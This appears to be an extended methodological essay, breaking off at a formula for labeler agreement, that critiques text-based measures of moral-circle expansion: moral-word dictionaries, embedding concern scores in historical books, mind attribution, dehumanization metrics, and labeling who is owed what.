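Results can depend on which dictionary of moral words is used. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of the dictionary. The original and its 2019 successor share 281 words, less than half of the original and about 14% of the successor. Nearly 90% of the words in the largest version appear in neither of the other two. Wang and Inbar describe earlier research on American political texts in which the link between ideology and moral language was inconsistent and depended on the dictionary.

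A researcher who can choose words after seeing the results can get many different results. Haidt's 2012 blog post *Which party owns which words?* is a small example. Haidt checked whether Republicans in Congress use more of the language of authority. The word "respect" leaned Democratic. A commenter pointed out that liberals often call for respect for people's dignity, so Haidt replaced it with "obedience", which leaned Republican as predicted. The replacement is sensible, but he made it after seeing the result for "respect".

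Words also change over time. *HALTT* (2026), a study of terms that people now use as insults, found "swine" 37,265 times in an archive covering two centuries of print and 237 times in a modern corpus. Earlier writers mostly used the word for pigs. The moral lists have the same weakness, and it probably doesn't affect both halves equally. "Communism" and "terrorism", both communal entries, hardly existed in English in 1800 and could only become more common. The universalist entry "empathy" arrived in the twentieth century, but it is much rarer than "war" or "care". Words popular in the nineteenth century, such as "benevolence" and "humanity", are missing from the lists. Leaving them out should make early books look less universalist than they were, so including them might well make the decline steeper.

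Translating the word lists adds more errors. More than a quarter of universalist matches in Italian come from "fare*", the everyday verb for "to do" or "to make". One of the most frequent French entries is "également", which often just means "also". The German list includes "liebe*" (love), which has no counterpart in the English one. Universalist words make up 1.53% of Spanish text and 0.31% of British text, but this doesn't mean that Spanish authors are five times as universalist. The Italian trend is still downward after removing the three most common words, including "fare*", so that error doesn't explain the decline.

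The trouble comes mainly from translating words one at a time. The Japanese version of the original dictionary needed 718 terms for 324 English entries, according to *Morality-based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* (2021). Translating whole passages works better. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026), classifiers recognized the moral content of posts translated from English into Polish almost as well as that of the originals, presumably because the surrounding words show which sense the author meant. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) partly addressed the problem for single words by translating each term back into English and having native speakers check the doubtful ones.

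### Language as a barometer

Jetter acknowledges that words are an indirect measure but defends them as a "consistent, comparable barometer", based on studies that link language to conduct such as saving, cheating and voting. If language reflects attitudes in these cases, a large shift in attitudes toward humanity should show up to some degree in millions of books. This is a reasonable argument for looking at books, but it gives less support to this particular word list, because most of those studies measured other features of language.

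A more direct test compares people's use of the dictionary's words with what they say they care about. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language*, did this for 2,688 Facebook users who had filled in a questionnaire on the moral foundations. Using virtue words was associated with greater concern for care and purity, and using vice words with less concern for authority. The reported associations don't include fairness or loyalty, which make up half of the foundations in Jetter's score. People can also express a moral concern without using any listed word. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) gives the example of a fan who vows to support a team forever, and reports that methods using all of a person's words predicted moral concerns better than methods using only explicitly moral words.

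Jetter could reply that an imperfect count can still track change if its errors stay constant over time. Some errors probably do, such as those from ignoring negation, since there is no obvious reason why writers in 1990 would negate "compassion" much more often than writers in 1810. But scientific prose grew and new political words appeared over the same period as the trend, so the errors they cause are not constant.

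Reading the words in context would help to separate these possibilities. When Haidt, Graham and Brian Nosek analyzed church sermons, raw counts supported most of their predictions about liberal and conservative preachers, and counting only passages that endorsed a moral foundation supported all of them. So raw counts can work fairly well. But sermons are about morality, while Google Books also includes chemistry textbooks and railway law, so raw counts may be less reliable there.

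## Measuring how close words for beings lie to words of concern

Word embeddings capture some of the context that word counts leave out, and they still work on millions of books. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, which a program learns from the words that appear around that word. Using embeddings, Leach and colleagues found that English words for people, animals and places have moved slightly closer to words such as "care" and "sympathy" since the 1830s, although Jetter's counts of moral words fell over much the same period.

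### How a program places words

The usual introduction to this method is a gap-filling exercise. *Speciesism in everyday language* (Leach, Kitchin and colleagues, 2022) uses the phrase "please put the ____ on the table". The program starts with random numbers for every word. It predicts the missing word from the others, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer, "knife", more likely next time. After millions of examples, words that fit the same gaps have similar numbers.

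The models for old books come from Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*. The ones Leach and colleagues chose use a method called skip-gram, which runs the exercise in reverse: given "knife", the program predicts the words up to four places before and after it. Each word has a vector **w** of 300 numbers, and each possible neighbor has a second vector **c** for its role as a neighbor. The program sets the probability of meeting neighbor *c* near word *w* to

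$$\hat p(c\mid w)\propto \exp(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf c)$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Training raises this sum for neighbors that really occur and lowers it for words drawn at random.

To compare two words, researchers take the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf u,\mathbf v)=\frac{\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf v}{\lVert\mathbf u\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v\rVert}$$

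This cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It measures how similar the words' usual contexts are, which differs somewhat from how often the words appear together. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* that synonyms that replace each other can be close without ever sharing a sentence. A high cosine between "sister" and "care" therefore means that the two words appear in similar contexts. Sentences like "she took care of her sister" contribute to this, but so do any other contexts the words share.

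Embeddings pick up associations that people recognize. In one study that Durrheim and colleagues review, people rated how masculine or feminine 54 words seemed, including "boxing" and "nanny". Their ratings correlated at 0.88 with scores from a model trained on Google News. The correlation was 0.70 for race and 0.52 for class.

### One model per decade

Hamilton and colleagues trained a separate model on the books of each decade. Because each model starts from random numbers, its axes are arbitrary, like those of two maps of the same town drawn with different directions at the top. They therefore rotated each decade's model to fit the next one as closely as possible:

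$$\mathbf R^{(t)}=\arg\min_{\mathbf Q^\top\mathbf Q=\mathbf I}\lVert \mathbf Q\mathbf W^{(t)}-\mathbf W^{(t+1)}\rVert_F$$

Here **W**⁽ᵗ⁾ holds all the word vectors of decade *t*, and **Q** can be any rotation or reflection. After this step, a researcher can compare a word's vectors from different decades and see, for example, that "gay" moved from words like "happy" toward words like "lesbian".

The rotation doesn't affect the score Leach and colleagues use, although they mention it as the step that makes decades comparable. Rotating a model leaves the angles between its word vectors unchanged, so the cosine of "sister" and "care" in the 1850s is the same before and after. Their comparison requires a cosine of 0.3 to mean the same thing in the 1830s as in the 1990s, and no rotation can guarantee that.

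Hamilton and colleagues tested the models against 28 shifts in meaning that earlier scholars had documented. Skip-gram trained on all the English Google books got the direction of every shift right, but these were mostly large changes, like that of "gay". When they searched the same collection for the words that had changed most, they found mostly scientific terms, because the mix of books had changed, so they used fiction instead.

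### The concern score

The score of a being is its average similarity to words of concern minus its average similarity to words of indifference. If *C* is the list of concern words and *I* the list of indifference words, the raw score of a being *e* in decade *t* is

$$d_t(e)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\cos(\mathbf e_t,\mathbf c_t)-\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\cos(\mathbf e_t,\mathbf i_t)$$

Dividing by the standard deviation of that decade's raw scores gives the concern score. The method adapts the Word Embedding Association Test, a common test of bias in embeddings. Other researchers have used that test to compare, for instance, how close male and female names lie to words about careers.

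Here is a worked example with invented cosines, two words on each list, and a standard deviation of 0.10 in both decades.

| Being and decade | "care" | "sympathy" | "neglect" | "apathy" | Raw score | Concern score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sister", 1850s | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| "sister", 1950s | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| "stranger", 1850s | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.02 | −0.2 |
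| "stranger", 1950s | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

Both scores rise, and the score for "stranger" rises more. But the average similarity of "sister" to the concern words is 0.32 in both decades, and its score rises only because the word has become less similar to "neglect". The score also depends on the divisor. If the scores of all the beings had bunched together by the 1950s, so that the standard deviation was 0.08, "sister" would score 2.25 with the same cosines.

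Leach and colleagues evidently divide by the standard deviation without first subtracting the average. Subtracting it would make the average score zero in every decade, so there could be no overall trend.

### What English books yield

The 84 words for beings, some of which come from the Moral Expansiveness Scale, form six groups of fourteen:

| Group | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | husband, mother, niece | 1.48 |
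| Ingroup | colleague, neighbour, patriot | 0.80 |
| Animals | dog, cow, snake | 0.62 |
| Marginalized | blacks, Jew, woman, disabled, pauper | 0.29 |
| Environment | forest, river, planet | 0.26 |
| Outgroup | foreigner, stranger, rival, invader | −0.49 |

The concern list has eighteen words, all forms of "care", "concern", "compassion", "help" and "sympathy". The eleven words on the indifference list are "apathy", "unconcerned" and forms of "disregard", "indifference" and "neglect".

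Scores rose between the 1830s and the 1990s, with a coefficient of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.18). The symbol Leach and colleagues use for this coefficient usually means the change per standard deviation of time. If it means that here, the average being's score rose by roughly 0.4 over the whole period, since seventeen decades span about 3.3 standard deviations. By comparison, the gap between family and outgroups is almost 2. Leach and colleagues call the upward trends "generally quite modest" and note that differences between groups are typically larger.

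They also tested whether concern grew more for some beings than for others. If the moral circle expands in Singer's sense, concern should grow most for beings at its edge, whereas a general "rising tide" would raise concern about equally for all beings. They compared the beings with the highest scores to those with the lowest, found no difference in growth, and concluded that there was a general rising tide. That conclusion is too confident, because the estimated difference was 0.04 with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.19, so either group could have gained faster than the other by more than the average trend.

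Scores for marginalized groups did rise faster than those for family and ingroups, by 0.25 (0.02 to 0.47). Without the marginalized groups, the overall trend falls to 0.08, which implies a trend of about 0.3 for those groups alone. By the end of the period, their scores were indistinguishable from those of ingroups. This is the study's most interesting result for anyone who thinks the moral circle has expanded, but it depends on fourteen words. Three of them, "disabled", "elderly" and "unemployed", became common names for people who receive public services, so phrases like "care of the elderly" probably account for some of the rise. Such phrases reflect a kind of concern, but they can also appear in documents like budgets. The list also leaves out "slave" and "negro", so the scores miss much of what nineteenth-century authors wrote about Black people.

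Several checks support the overall trend. An unstandardized version of the score also rose, so dividing by a shrinking standard deviation doesn't explain the trend. A different list of care words gave similar results. Language about these beings became more positive in general, but the trend in concern held when Leach and colleagues controlled for positivity (0.09) and when they controlled for how often each being was mentioned (0.14).

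The researchers found that concern in one decade predicted positivity in later ones (0.06), while positivity didn't predict later concern (0.01). They suggest that talk of concern may restrain open prejudice. The two confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the evidence that the influence runs only one way is weak.

The trend was also about the same (0.13) in Google's fiction and in the Corpus of Historical American English, a smaller collection with a balanced mix of genres, so scientific books alone probably didn't produce the rise. But many words were too rare in these collections, which left 38 beings and seven concern words. Only three of the 38 are marginalized ("native", "Jew" and "woman") and two are outgroups, so the evidence for an extra rise for marginalized people still comes from one corpus.

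Leach and colleagues point to the order of the groups, with family at the top and outgroups at the bottom, as a test of validity. The top and bottom match questionnaire answers, but the middle matches less well. Animals come above marginalized people, whereas Americans answering the scale put stigmatized people well above even chimpanzees and dolphins. The outgroup also ranks below rivers and forests, perhaps because half its words name opponents, such as "adversary" and "invader", rather than strangers.

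Style may explain the odd middle of the ranking. "Care" and "help" are everyday words that belong in stories, as are "mother", "dog" and "bear". "Disregard" and "apathy" are more formal, like "emigrant", "competitor" and "opposition". If the score partly measures how everyday a word is, it would rank dogs above paupers regardless of how people felt about either. And if English prose became plainer after the 1830s, many scores could rise together.

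The order of the groups is averaged over the whole period, so it can't confirm the changes. *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (2026) argues that historical measures of this kind need validation against expert judgments or outside historical evidence. For example, a historian who hasn't seen the results could use other sources to predict in which decades the score for "blacks" or "woman" should change most.

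### Pets, pigs and dolphins

The group's earlier study of speciesism, giving a being less consideration because of its species, used nearly the same score on mostly modern English. It combined seven models, trained on material ranging from telephone conversations and film scripts to about 100 billion words of Google News. The researchers compared words for humans with words for pets, appealing wild animals such as dolphins, food animals such as pigs, and unappealing wild animals such as snakes. They also used a second pair of word lists, one for value ("precious", "important") and one for worthlessness ("useless", "inferior").

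They report differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages in standard deviations. On concern, humans scored above appealing wild animals (0.86), unappealing ones (0.83) and food animals (0.58), but not detectably above pets (0.26). Pets scored above all the other animals. On value, humans scored above every animal group, including pets (0.42). The researchers also scored words for worthless objects, such as "rubble" and "garbage". Humans scored above these objects by 1.30 on concern, which helps show how large the other differences are.

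Most of these results match what people tell psychologists, which is decent evidence that the score captures something about moral standing. However, food animals scored *higher* on concern than appealing wild animals did (0.36), although people slaughter pigs and lambs by the million and generally admire dolphins. This is probably because farmers look after their animals, while hardly anyone looks after wild dolphins. A manual on the care of sheep brings "sheep" closer to "care", and the recipe instruction "carve the lamb with care" does the same for "lamb".

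The worthless objects would also make a good control for the historical trend. If "rubble" and "garbage" moved toward "care" as fast as "foreigner" did between the 1830s and the 1990s, the trend would reflect a general change in English rather than a change in moral concern. The historical paper describes no such check.

### Other uses of "care" and "help"

Sheep are one example of a wider problem, which is that an embedding has one vector per word and so blends all the word's uses. Among the words of concern, "concerning his son" usually means "about his son", "concerns" can be businesses, and "help" appears in "cannot help laughing". Among the words for beings, "bear" counts as an animal even when it is a verb, and "nature" counts as part of the environment even in "the nature of the contract".

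Some of the concern words have also changed in use over time. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used embeddings by decade to assign words to the moral foundations. They found that "help" moved from sanctity to care around 1880. Four of the eighteen concern words are forms of "help". When concern words change in meaning, the scores of all the beings can shift together, which would look the same as a rise in concern for all of them.

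### When the reformer writes "neglected"

A more basic difficulty is that people who object to indifference have to mention it. When a Victorian reformer protests on behalf of "neglected children", the phrase puts "children" next to "neglected" and so pulls it toward the indifference list. "The law is indifferent to the pauper" does the same to "pauper". Conversely, "Why should we care about foreigners?" pulls "foreigners" toward the words of concern, even if the writer thinks we shouldn't care.

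Words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts, so the problem isn't limited to a few phrases. A sentence about parents caring for their children may be otherwise identical to one about parents neglecting them. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which lead standard models to put "hot" and "cold" close together. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) reports the same difficulty and adds information about opposites to the training to reduce it. The models trained on old books have no such correction. Their concern score is therefore a small difference between two similarities that tend to move together, and a modest change in how people phrase their complaints could affect it.

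The rise in scores may understate the growth in concern. If protest grew over the two centuries, as the histories of abolition, temperance and animal welfare suggest, it should have pushed scores down, but they rose anyway. This argument requires that protests using these particular words grew, which nobody has shown. Scores could also rise while concern fell, since a society that stopped complaining about neglected children because it had stopped noticing them would get a higher score.

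In at least one case, an association between words moved in the opposite direction to the moral change it seemed to describe. Durrheim and colleagues recount a study by Rodman, who trained models on 3,105 *New York Times* articles with "equality" in the headline and found that "social" and "equality" drifted apart between 1855 and 1955. Rodman knew that writers had used "social equality" as a euphemism in arguments over racial segregation and that the euphemism was dying out, so she concluded that the association inversely tracked racial progress. Without that knowledge, a reader could have taken the drift as a sign that the ideal was fading.

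Durrheim and colleagues quote a British government policy that unaccompanied asylum-seeking children should receive "the necessary services and support". They think it conveys both sympathetic care for the children and distrust of asylum seekers, but an embedding would register mostly the care. Leach and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that a novel such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* can arouse concern by describing slavery vividly, without using any word from their list.

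### Common words and rare words

The two lists also differ in word frequency, since "care" and "help" are much more common in English than "apathy" and "neglecting". This difference can affect the score. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same formula, a difference of average cosines, is sensitive to how often words occur.

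Researchers scored words for gender by subtracting their similarity to "he" from their similarity to "she", using models trained on Wikipedia. They then deleted sentences containing "he" at random, until about 10,000 of some 12 million uses remained, and retrained the models. The scores changed even though the meanings of the other words had not. With one popular method, GloVe, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". With skip-gram, another method, the distortion mostly affected common words, which scored as more female as "he" became rarer.

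Common words such as "mother" or "river" could therefore get higher concern scores simply because the indifference words became rarer relative to the rest. Leach and colleagues controlled for the frequency of the words for beings but not of the words on the two lists, and they cite evidence that "care" has become more frequent in recent decades. The effect could also lower scores. A proof by Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, shows why the test goes wrong. The length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is, and a cosine divides by that length. A being with equal ties to "care" and "apathy" will therefore score zero only if those two words are equally common.

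Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that the choice of comparison words can reverse a result. In their model, "door" is more masculine than "curtain" when the comparison words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more feminine when they are "man" and "woman". Both results are highly significant by the usual test. Longer word lists should give more stable results, and Leach and colleagues found a reassuringly similar trend with a second list of care words.

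Word frequency can make a score look valid for the wrong reason. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) reports that negative associations with names in regional text predicted racial animus, but only through how often those names appeared.

Valentini and colleagues shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, which destroys every association but keeps the word frequencies, and models trained on the shuffled text still placed common words close together. To test for this problem, someone could shuffle the words in each decade's books and compute the concern scores again. Any trend in the shuffled text would be an artifact, which could be subtracted from the trend in the original books.

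### Being moralized and being cared about

Other researchers use old texts to trace moralization, the process by which something becomes a moral issue. Moralization is easy to confuse with growing concern, since both bring a word closer to moral vocabulary. Xie and colleagues measure whether a word is morally relevant, whether its associations are positive or negative, and which moral foundation it fits. "Foreigner" and "Jew" were among the words that gained moral relevance fastest, and the category for "Jew" was degradation. Writers who vilify a group make it morally relevant without including it in the moral circle, and they are usually trying to exclude it.

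HistMoral, a more elaborate system by Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, starts from living people. In word-association experiments, participants see a word such as "smoking" and answer with whatever comes to mind. If a word has *T* answers, of which *M* are moral terms, *P* of them positive and *N* negative, then

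$$\text{relevance}=\frac{M}{T}\qquad\qquad \text{polarity}=\frac{P-N}{2T}+\frac12$$

A polarity of 0.5 means that positive and negative moral answers balance. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these scores from how writers used each word in the 2000s, then applied it to American texts back to the 1850s. On words held back from training, its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.669 for relevance and 0.675 for polarity. These are good results, but they leave more than half of the variation unexplained and cover only the present. Applying the network to the 1850s assumes that the link between how people use a word and what it brings to mind was much the same then.

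Ramezani and colleagues used the Corpus of Historical American English because Google releases its books only in fragments of up to five words. For example, no fragment of "cared nothing for the welfare of foreigners" would contain both "cared" and "foreigners". This limit also affects the models behind the main trend in concern.

The researchers tested HistMoral on historical cases that earlier research had found to be heavily moralized. Diseases such as cholera and smallpox had higher moral relevance than random words, by more than two standard deviations, and more negative polarity. Countries also gained relevance and became more negative in wartime, and these changes were larger for losers than for winners. These results make sense for a measure of moralization, but a researcher who took moral relevance as a sign of membership in the moral circle would place smallpox well inside it, even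 though people have no moral obligations to a disease.

Polarity doesn't solve this. Suppose 100 people respond to "cholera" and 100 to "slave", and 20 in each group answer with a negative moral term and nobody with a positive one. For "cholera" the answers are words like "evil" and "harm", and for "slave" they are words like "cruelty" and "injustice". Both get a relevance of 0.20 and a polarity of 0.40, even though people are condemning the disease itself in the first case and what someone did to a person in the second. Only a reader of the whole passage can tell which is being condemned.

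## Measuring how passages portray a being and what they say it is owed

Besides expressing care or sympathy, writers can describe a being's pain or say what others owe it. They can also exclude people from the moral circle by comparing them to rats. Researchers have developed measures for all of this. Some still use word vectors, while others require a person or a language model to read whole passages.

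### Describing a mind

Mind attribution means describing a being as able to act and plan (agency) or to feel (experience). In surveys, people see robots as having agency but little experience, and babies as having experience but little agency. Experience is more relevant to whether a being belongs in the moral circle, at least for anyone who agrees with Singer that only beings with feelings have interests.

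Ash, Stammbach and Tobia (2023), in *What is (and was) a person?*, score both from text. They took twenty agency words, such as "decide", "plan" and "guilty", and twenty experience words, such as "pain", "hunger" and "joy", and averaged the vectors in each list. With **a** and **p** as the two averages, a being *e* gets the scores

$$\text{agency}(e)=\cos(\mathbf e,\mathbf a)\qquad\qquad \text{experience}(e)=\cos(\mathbf e,\mathbf p)$$

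One of the agency words is "help", which Leach and colleagues count as a word of concern. A word vector barely distinguishes women helping people from people helping women, so the same sentences can raise both the agency score and the concern score.

To check the scores, the researchers had people rate 255 beings and things. Each respondent rated 100 of them from 1 to 10 on a single property, such as the capacity to feel hunger. The final sample had 3,181 responses. For a preselected list of 31 kinds of people and animals, the ranking from the text scores was much like the respondents' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.58 for agency and 0.83 for experience. For all 255, which include inanimate things such as trousers and cheese, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.50. The historical results come from a different collection, the Corpus of Historical American English. With vectors trained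 on its recent decades, the correlations for the full list were only 0.40 and 0.36.

Even the high correlations are weak evidence that the text scores distinguish agency from experience, because respondents' own ratings of the two correlated at 0.94 on the short list. A single score for having a mind in general would have passed both checks. A harder test compares the difference between the two text scores with the difference between the two ratings. These differences match to some extent (0.41 on the full list, compared with 0.14 for a simple count of nearby mind words).

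In the text scores, "dad" leans further toward feeling than "baby" does, although respondents thought the opposite. "Father" leans much less that way than "dad", so the difference between those two words must come from the kind of writing in which each appears. In the rankings of 31, "chimpanzee" is 15 places too low on experience. On agency, "fish", which is also a verb, is 17 places too high, and "fetus" 14.

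People's ratings can also reflect a being's situation more than its mind. Respondents put slaves among the ten entities whose rated experience most exceeded their rated agency, alongside lambs, puppies and infants. Enslaved adults could plan and decide as well as anyone, but other people stopped them from acting on their decisions.

### Women and animals since the 1820s

For the historical analysis, Ash and colleagues trained separate vectors for each decade of the 475-million-word Corpus of Historical American English. They repeated the training ten times per decade on resampled sentences to see how much the scores varied by chance. The table gives the gaps between groups in selected decades.

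| Decade | Agency: women minus men | Experience: women minus men | Experience: domesticated minus wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820s | −0.080 | 0.021 | −0.018 |
| 1870s | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| 1920s | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.008 |
| 1960s | −0.036 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| 1970s | −0.005 | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| 1980s | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 1990s | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| 2000s | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.062 |
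| 2010s | −0.006 | 0.015 | 0.075 |

The agency gap between men and women closed, though not steadily. It had vanished by the 1870s, reopened in the 1880s, and returned from the 1940s to the 1960s. Ash and colleagues link its narrowest points to the campaign for the vote and the women's liberation movement. That is plausible, but a trend that reverses this often will match some events by chance. Another possible explanation they suggest is that later books had more female authors, but they couldn't check this because the collection doesn't record who wrote each book.

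In the 1820s, a century before women won the vote nationally, American texts already associated feeling more with women than with men. The association grew for decades and then weakened as women gained rights. A rising experience score would therefore have been a poor sign of moral progress for women, and agency is the better score to track. For animals, experience is the better score, since few people campaign for animals to be seen as more capable of planning. Adding the two scores into one measure of "mind" would make progress harder to see for both groups.

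Domesticated animals' scores for experience rose relative to those of wild animals, most sharply after 1980, while their scores for agency showed no trend. The researchers point out that the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals began in 1980, although the biggest step in the table comes two decades later. The rise looks solid. "Mouse" acquired its computer sense in these years, which may have lowered the wild group's score, but the rise also appears when domesticated animals are compared with everything in the survey that isn't an animal. "Chicken" and "turkey" are oddly classed as wild, but moving them to the domesticated group doesn't change the result.

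The averages do not show which animals account for the increase. Three of the nine domesticated words are "cat", "dog" and "kitten", so warmer writing about pets could produce much of the trend without any change in how authors describe pigs or how farmers treat them.

### Dehumanization and the choice of label

Researchers use mind attribution to find signs that writers include a being, and measures of dehumanization to find signs that they exclude people. In *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) scored four signs of exclusion in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015, using words for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people.

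| Sign | How they scored it |
|---|---|
| Negative evaluation | How pleasant the words in the same paragraph are; the attitude that the verb implies toward the group; how pleasant the 500 words nearest to the group's label are |
| Denied agency | The share of verbs that put the group in control; how powerful the 500 nearest words are |
| Moral disgust | Cosine similarity to the average of words such as "disgust" and "sin" |
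| Vermin metaphor | Cosine similarity to the average of words such as "rats" and "cockroaches" |

Sympathetic writing about victims contains unpleasant words. This problem also affects the concern score, and the verb scores address it. The researchers' example, "A violently attacked B", is grim, but the writer probably has nothing against B. A list of 900 verbs therefore scores the writer's attitude to each party separately. For "attack", the scores are −0.6 for the attacker and 0.23 for the victim.

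Few sentences have the simple form the method requires. In 2015, only 39 instances with "homosexual" did. The method also ignores negation, so a 1986 report that the Constitution does not protect private homosexual relations scored +0.73, as if the writer approved of them.

On most of the measures, the *Times* portrayed gay people more humanely over time, and the word "gay" became less associated with disgust and vermin. The main finding is that "homosexual" was used in more dehumanizing ways than "gay" on every measure, and on several its use became more dehumanizing over time. In 2015 the words nearest to "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality", while those nearest to "homosexual" included "bestiality", "pedophilia" and "abhorrent".

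The most likely explanation is that the mix of people using the older word changed. The *Times* began to use "gay" in its own voice in 1987, and by 2013 it limited "homosexual" to sexual activity, clinical matters, quotations and paraphrases. Suppose 100 friendly and 100 hostile passages all use "homosexual". Later, 300 friendly passages use "gay", and 50 hostile ones still use "homosexual". Hostile passages have fallen from half of the total to a seventh, yet "homosexual" now appears only in hostile ones.

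In Gallup polls that Mendelsohn and colleagues cite, the share of Americans who thought gay relations should be legal rose from 32% in 1986 to 73% in 2019. Anyone tracking that word alone would wrongly conclude that gay people had been losing acceptance.

This matters for any study that follows a fixed list of words across two centuries, as Leach and colleagues do with "pauper" and "blacks". If writers who speak kindly of a group drop a label first, the label's score falls even if attitudes toward the group improve. A better approach is to combine all the names a group had in each decade, weighted by how often writers used them. The *Times* study did this too, although it had to leave out "queer" and "trans", which mostly meant other things in the early years.

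News events also affect the scores. The words around "gay" were more negative in 1999 than in almost any other year, after the murder of Matthew Shepard, a gay student in Wyoming, drew national attention to anti-gay violence. The researchers also had people rate the views expressed in the most and least dehumanizing paragraphs. Ratings of the two groups differed most for the views of people mentioned in the articles and least for the views of the writers. The scores therefore largely reflect hostility the newspaper reported.

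The raters confirmed three of the four vector measures they checked, but not denied agency, for which they gave similar ratings to the highest- and lowest-scoring paragraphs (p = 0.19). One of the two agency measures also rose while the other fell. Ash and colleagues also found agency the harder dimension to measure, at least with their preferred vectors, so claims about who gained or lost agency call for extra caution.

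In a later study, *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) combined word vectors with a language model that picks out metaphorical words, and applied the method to 400,000 American tweets about immigration. Conservatives used more dehumanizing metaphors overall, but among liberals, those furthest to the left used more metaphors of animals and other creatures. Some of these liberals were presumably mocking or condemning the comparison, or describing how others treated immigrants, so even a correctly detected metaphor does not show whether the writer endorses it.

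### Labeling who owes what to whom

A reader can settle that question by identifying what a passage demands and for whom. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) provides a scheme for this. A passage counts as a moralization if it uses a moral value to support a demand. Labelers mark the value, the demand, and up to four roles: the person making the demand, the addressee who should act on it, the beneficiary who would gain, and the "maleficiary" who would lose out.

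One of their examples is "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals." The value is care, the addressees are "we", and the beneficiaries are animals. Farmers and butchers would lose, but they don't appear in the sentence. This omission is typical. Moralizations in the collection name an average of 0.65 beneficiaries and only 0.10 maleficiaries, so readers usually have to infer from context who loses when a being gains.

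The corpus also shows roughly how much a dictionary measure overcounts. The researchers searched German debates, court reports, books and other texts for words that often signal morality, and collected 11,503 short passages. Only 21% moralized. That figure is probably too low, since experts who rechecked one part of the collection found many cases the first labelers had missed, raising the share there to 45%. Even so, most of the passages with moral words made no moral demand.

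To follow the moral circle, a labeler would need to answer one more question, which is for whose sake the demand is made. "Feed the slaves well, so that they can work" makes slaves the beneficiaries but grants them no moral standing. With that added, a simple score for a being *e* in decade *t* would be

$$O_t(e)=\frac{\text{passages that say something is owed to } e \text{ for its own sake}}{\text{passages that mention } e}$$

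The same labels would fill a table of who gains against who loses, which no measure based on word vectors can provide.

Other schemes record similar roles. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) labels whom a text presents as victimized, aided or harmful, and can pair a victim with an aggressor in the same passage. *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* (2026) has a language model tag groups in news stories as hero, threat or victim. Some stories cast immigrants as victims and the police as a threat, while others cast immigrants as the threat and the police as heroes. Counting how often immigrants and moral words appear together would not distinguish these two kinds of story.

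The instructions given to labelers can exclude some beings from the moral circle. *MOKA* (2023) marks who acts and who is affected in each moral event. Under its guideline, moral evaluation arises when the affected party "has agency and can be harmed or helped". Read strictly, that excludes infants and most animals. Similarly, the types of protagonist that Becker and colleagues describe are individuals, people in general, institutions and social groups, none of which fits an animal such as a cow.

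### One sentence and its opposite

Two invented sentences that make opposite demands in almost the same words show how far the methods differ. The dehumanization row assumes that the verb list treats "beat" like "attack".

| | "Parliament should not let drovers beat cattle, because cattle feel pain." | "Parliament should let drovers beat cattle, because cattle do not feel pain." |
|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution | "Pain" draws "cattle" toward experience | The same, and "do" draws "cattle" slightly toward agency |
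| Dehumanization (verb score) | Against the drovers, slightly for the cattle | The same |
| Roles: who should act | Parliament | Parliament |
| Roles: who gains | Cattle | Drovers |
| Roles: who loses | Drovers | Nobody, in the writer's view |

The first two methods score the sentences almost identically. "Do" is on the agency list, so the second sentence slightly raises the cattle's apparent agency, even though it denies that they feel anything. "Drovers" also moves closer to "pain", because the two words are only a few places apart. The other dehumanization measures add little here, and the vermin metaphor measure is useless for beings that really are animals.

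Only the role labels reverse, but they also raise a difficulty in the last row. A labeler who believes that cattle feel pain will want to enter them as the losers in the second sentence, but the writer says they lose nothing. To learn who was in the writer's moral circle, the labeler has to record the writer's view rather than their own.

### How well people agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between labelers with Cohen's kappa or a relative of it:

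$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

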